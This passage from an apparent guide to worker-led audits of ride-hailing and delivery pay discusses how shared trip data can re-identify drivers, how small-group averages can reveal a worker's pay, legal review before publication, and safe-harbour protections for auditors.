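A combination of common trips can also identify a driver. If 200 drivers made an airport run in the same hour, and one in 50 of them also made a second trip in the published record, only four drivers match both trips. A third trip that is equally common would probably leave only one driver.

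The union could publish the month instead of the hour, and a range of distances instead of the route, but outsiders could not then check whether traffic or a late hour explained an odd fare. The union could also drop the code numbers, as New York City does, but then nobody could follow one driver's pay over time.

The most persuasive examples are often the easiest to trace to a driver. Colorado organisers emphasised single rides where Uber had kept 80 percent or more of the fare. Averages conceal such rides. A union that wants to publicise one should get that driver's specific permission.

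A test can expose its participants even without detailed records. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026), 174 volunteers looked up the same Uber and Lyft rides at almost the same time. Thirty-seven of them checked one five-mile Lyft trip in Atlanta within one minute. Few other people would have looked up that exact trip, so Lyft could probably identify the volunteers in its logs.

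Uber apparently also identified volunteers in a Consumer Reports investigation. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Uber, Lyft, and Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), Derek Kravitz, the journalist behind the investigation, says his team removed names, phone numbers and some route details before giving Uber the data, but that Uber identified all 174 volunteers after publication. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) states that the data Uber received lacked the times and locations needed to match it to the company's records. Both accounts may be true, because Consumer Reports also released data publicly, which Uber could have used. Kravitz had received no reports of Uber punishing the drivers who took part.

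The missing details, however, let Uber object that the screenshots recorded the time only to the minute, while prices can change within seconds. More exact times would have helped settle that dispute, but they would also have made the volunteers easier to find. Uber's checking had some value too, since Consumer Reports corrected a handful of user errors. The correction may explain why Kravitz put the median gap between the lowest and highest price groups at 42 percent in July, when the article had put it at about 50 percent.

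### Averages from small groups

The Shipt Calculator told shoppers the average pay in their area only if at least ten other workers had registered there. Even so, someone who watched the average change could work out a newcomer's pay. If 11 shoppers earn an average of $423 a week, and the average rises to $430 when a twelfth joins, the newcomer earns

(12 × $430) − (11 × $423) = $507,

assuming that nobody else's pay has changed. If the tool rounded both averages to the nearest $10, the answer could be anything from $425 to $655.

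Here privacy and accuracy point the same way. If 41 percent of a random sample of 140 workers have lost pay, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. For a sample of 11 it is

1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 11) ≈ 0.29,

or 29 points. Volunteers are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger still. Auditors therefore lose little by leaving very small groups out of a report.

### Before publication

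A lawyer should review the project before data collection starts, while the design is still easy to change. The main questions then are what the workers' contracts forbid and whether any information is confidential. A second review can focus on wording, such as a result for volunteers that is presented as true of all workers, as in the title of Coworker.org's report on Shipt.

American courts generally protect an opinion if the author sets out the true facts behind it. Consumer Reports wrote that it believed some discounts were fake and explained how it had identified them. Uber responded with the example of a $12 trip reduced to $11 on a route where the median price was $10. Uber considers this a real discount, but Consumer Reports would count it as fake. Because Consumer Reports explained its test, readers can judge for themselves whether they agree.

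Review by outside experts can make auditors harder to intimidate. Teddy Downey, executive editor of the news service The Capitol Forum, said a vehement response from Instacart had deterred his team from looking further into the company's pricing. Kravitz's team later published a similar investigation, and he said the main difference was that statisticians and other specialists had reviewed the method.

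Notifying the company before publication can catch mistakes and help auditors rebut a later accusation that they did not care about the truth. Consumer Reports answered two or three rounds of Uber's questions before asking any of its own. But notice gives a company time to change its app, look for participants or ask a court to stop publication. A reasonable compromise is to send the method, the overall results and a deadline for reply, but withhold individual records. The company may then complain, as Uber did, that it could not check the data.

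Media liability insurance can pay for lawyers and damages in a defamation case. Policies differ on whether they cover contract and trade secret claims, and they usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing. A group has to buy insurance before a threat arrives, because insurers rarely cover a dispute the applicant already knows about.

Groups can also pool the cost of a legal defence. Reporters Shield, a membership scheme launched in 2023, defends investigative publishers against lawsuits meant to silence them. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, launched the same year, helps people who look for security flaws, so a pay audit would probably not qualify. Neither replaces the income of a courier who loses their account. A union's hardship fund could, and organisers should arrange one before they ask members for data.

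### Choosing where to take the findings

| Route | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Public report | Anyone can examine the method and use the results | The auditors face any lawsuit themselves, though anti-SLAPP law may help |
| Regulator | It may be able to inspect the company's own systems | It can take years or decline to act |
| Journalist | A newsroom adds its own checks and often its own lawyers | The auditors lose control of the wording and timing |
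| Union | It can bargain over the results without publishing workers' data | The company may dismiss the findings as partisan |
| Court | It can order the company to produce records | The company can demand the auditors' records too |

Auditors can combine these routes. Consumer Reports (2026) took its findings to the FTC in July, a month after publishing them. By then, Kravitz said, one chamber of Pennsylvania's legislature had passed a bill in response. After his team's earlier report on Instacart's price tests, the company stopped them.

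It can matter whether auditors publish first or go to a regulator first. Publishing first warns the company, which may change its system before an inspector arrives. Going to a regulator first avoids that but may delay publication, and the complaint may fail, as the first one about Glovo did. Findings that rest on an insider's documents should normally go to a lawyer or regulator first, because American whistleblower immunity does not cover publication.

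### Would a safe harbour help?

A safe harbour protects people from legal claims if they meet certain conditions. Most existing ones cover security research. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith work on security flaws. Under the same policy, creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites is not enough to justify a charge. But the policy doesn't bind companies, and the department can withdraw it. Many technology companies also promise not to sue people who follow their rules when reporting security flaws, but those promises would not cover an audit of pay.

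Proposals for broader protection have made slow progress. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to change its terms so that journalists and researchers could scrape data and use test accounts for public-interest projects that protected users' privacy. Facebook did not agree. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which US senators introduced in 2021 and again in 2023, would have put similar protection into law, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. The bill was written for social media, so it would not have protected an audit of Uber's pay.

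*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to commit not to sue good-faith researchers, and not to suspend their accounts without an independent check. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published standard terms that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems. Adoption is voluntary, and no major ride-hailing or delivery platform is known to have extended such a promise to audits of pay.

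Critics worry most about privacy. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a quiz app that an academic had built, so a university post does not guarantee responsible handling of data. Strict conditions on how data is stored and used would do more to prevent misuse than requiring researchers to have a university post, a rule that would also exclude most unions and the workers themselves.

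A promise not to sue would also not stop the platform from closing a courier's account, which is the most likely punishment. A safe harbour for worker audits would have to forbid closing accounts in retaliation for an audit, and give couriers a way to challenge a closure that the platform blames on something else.
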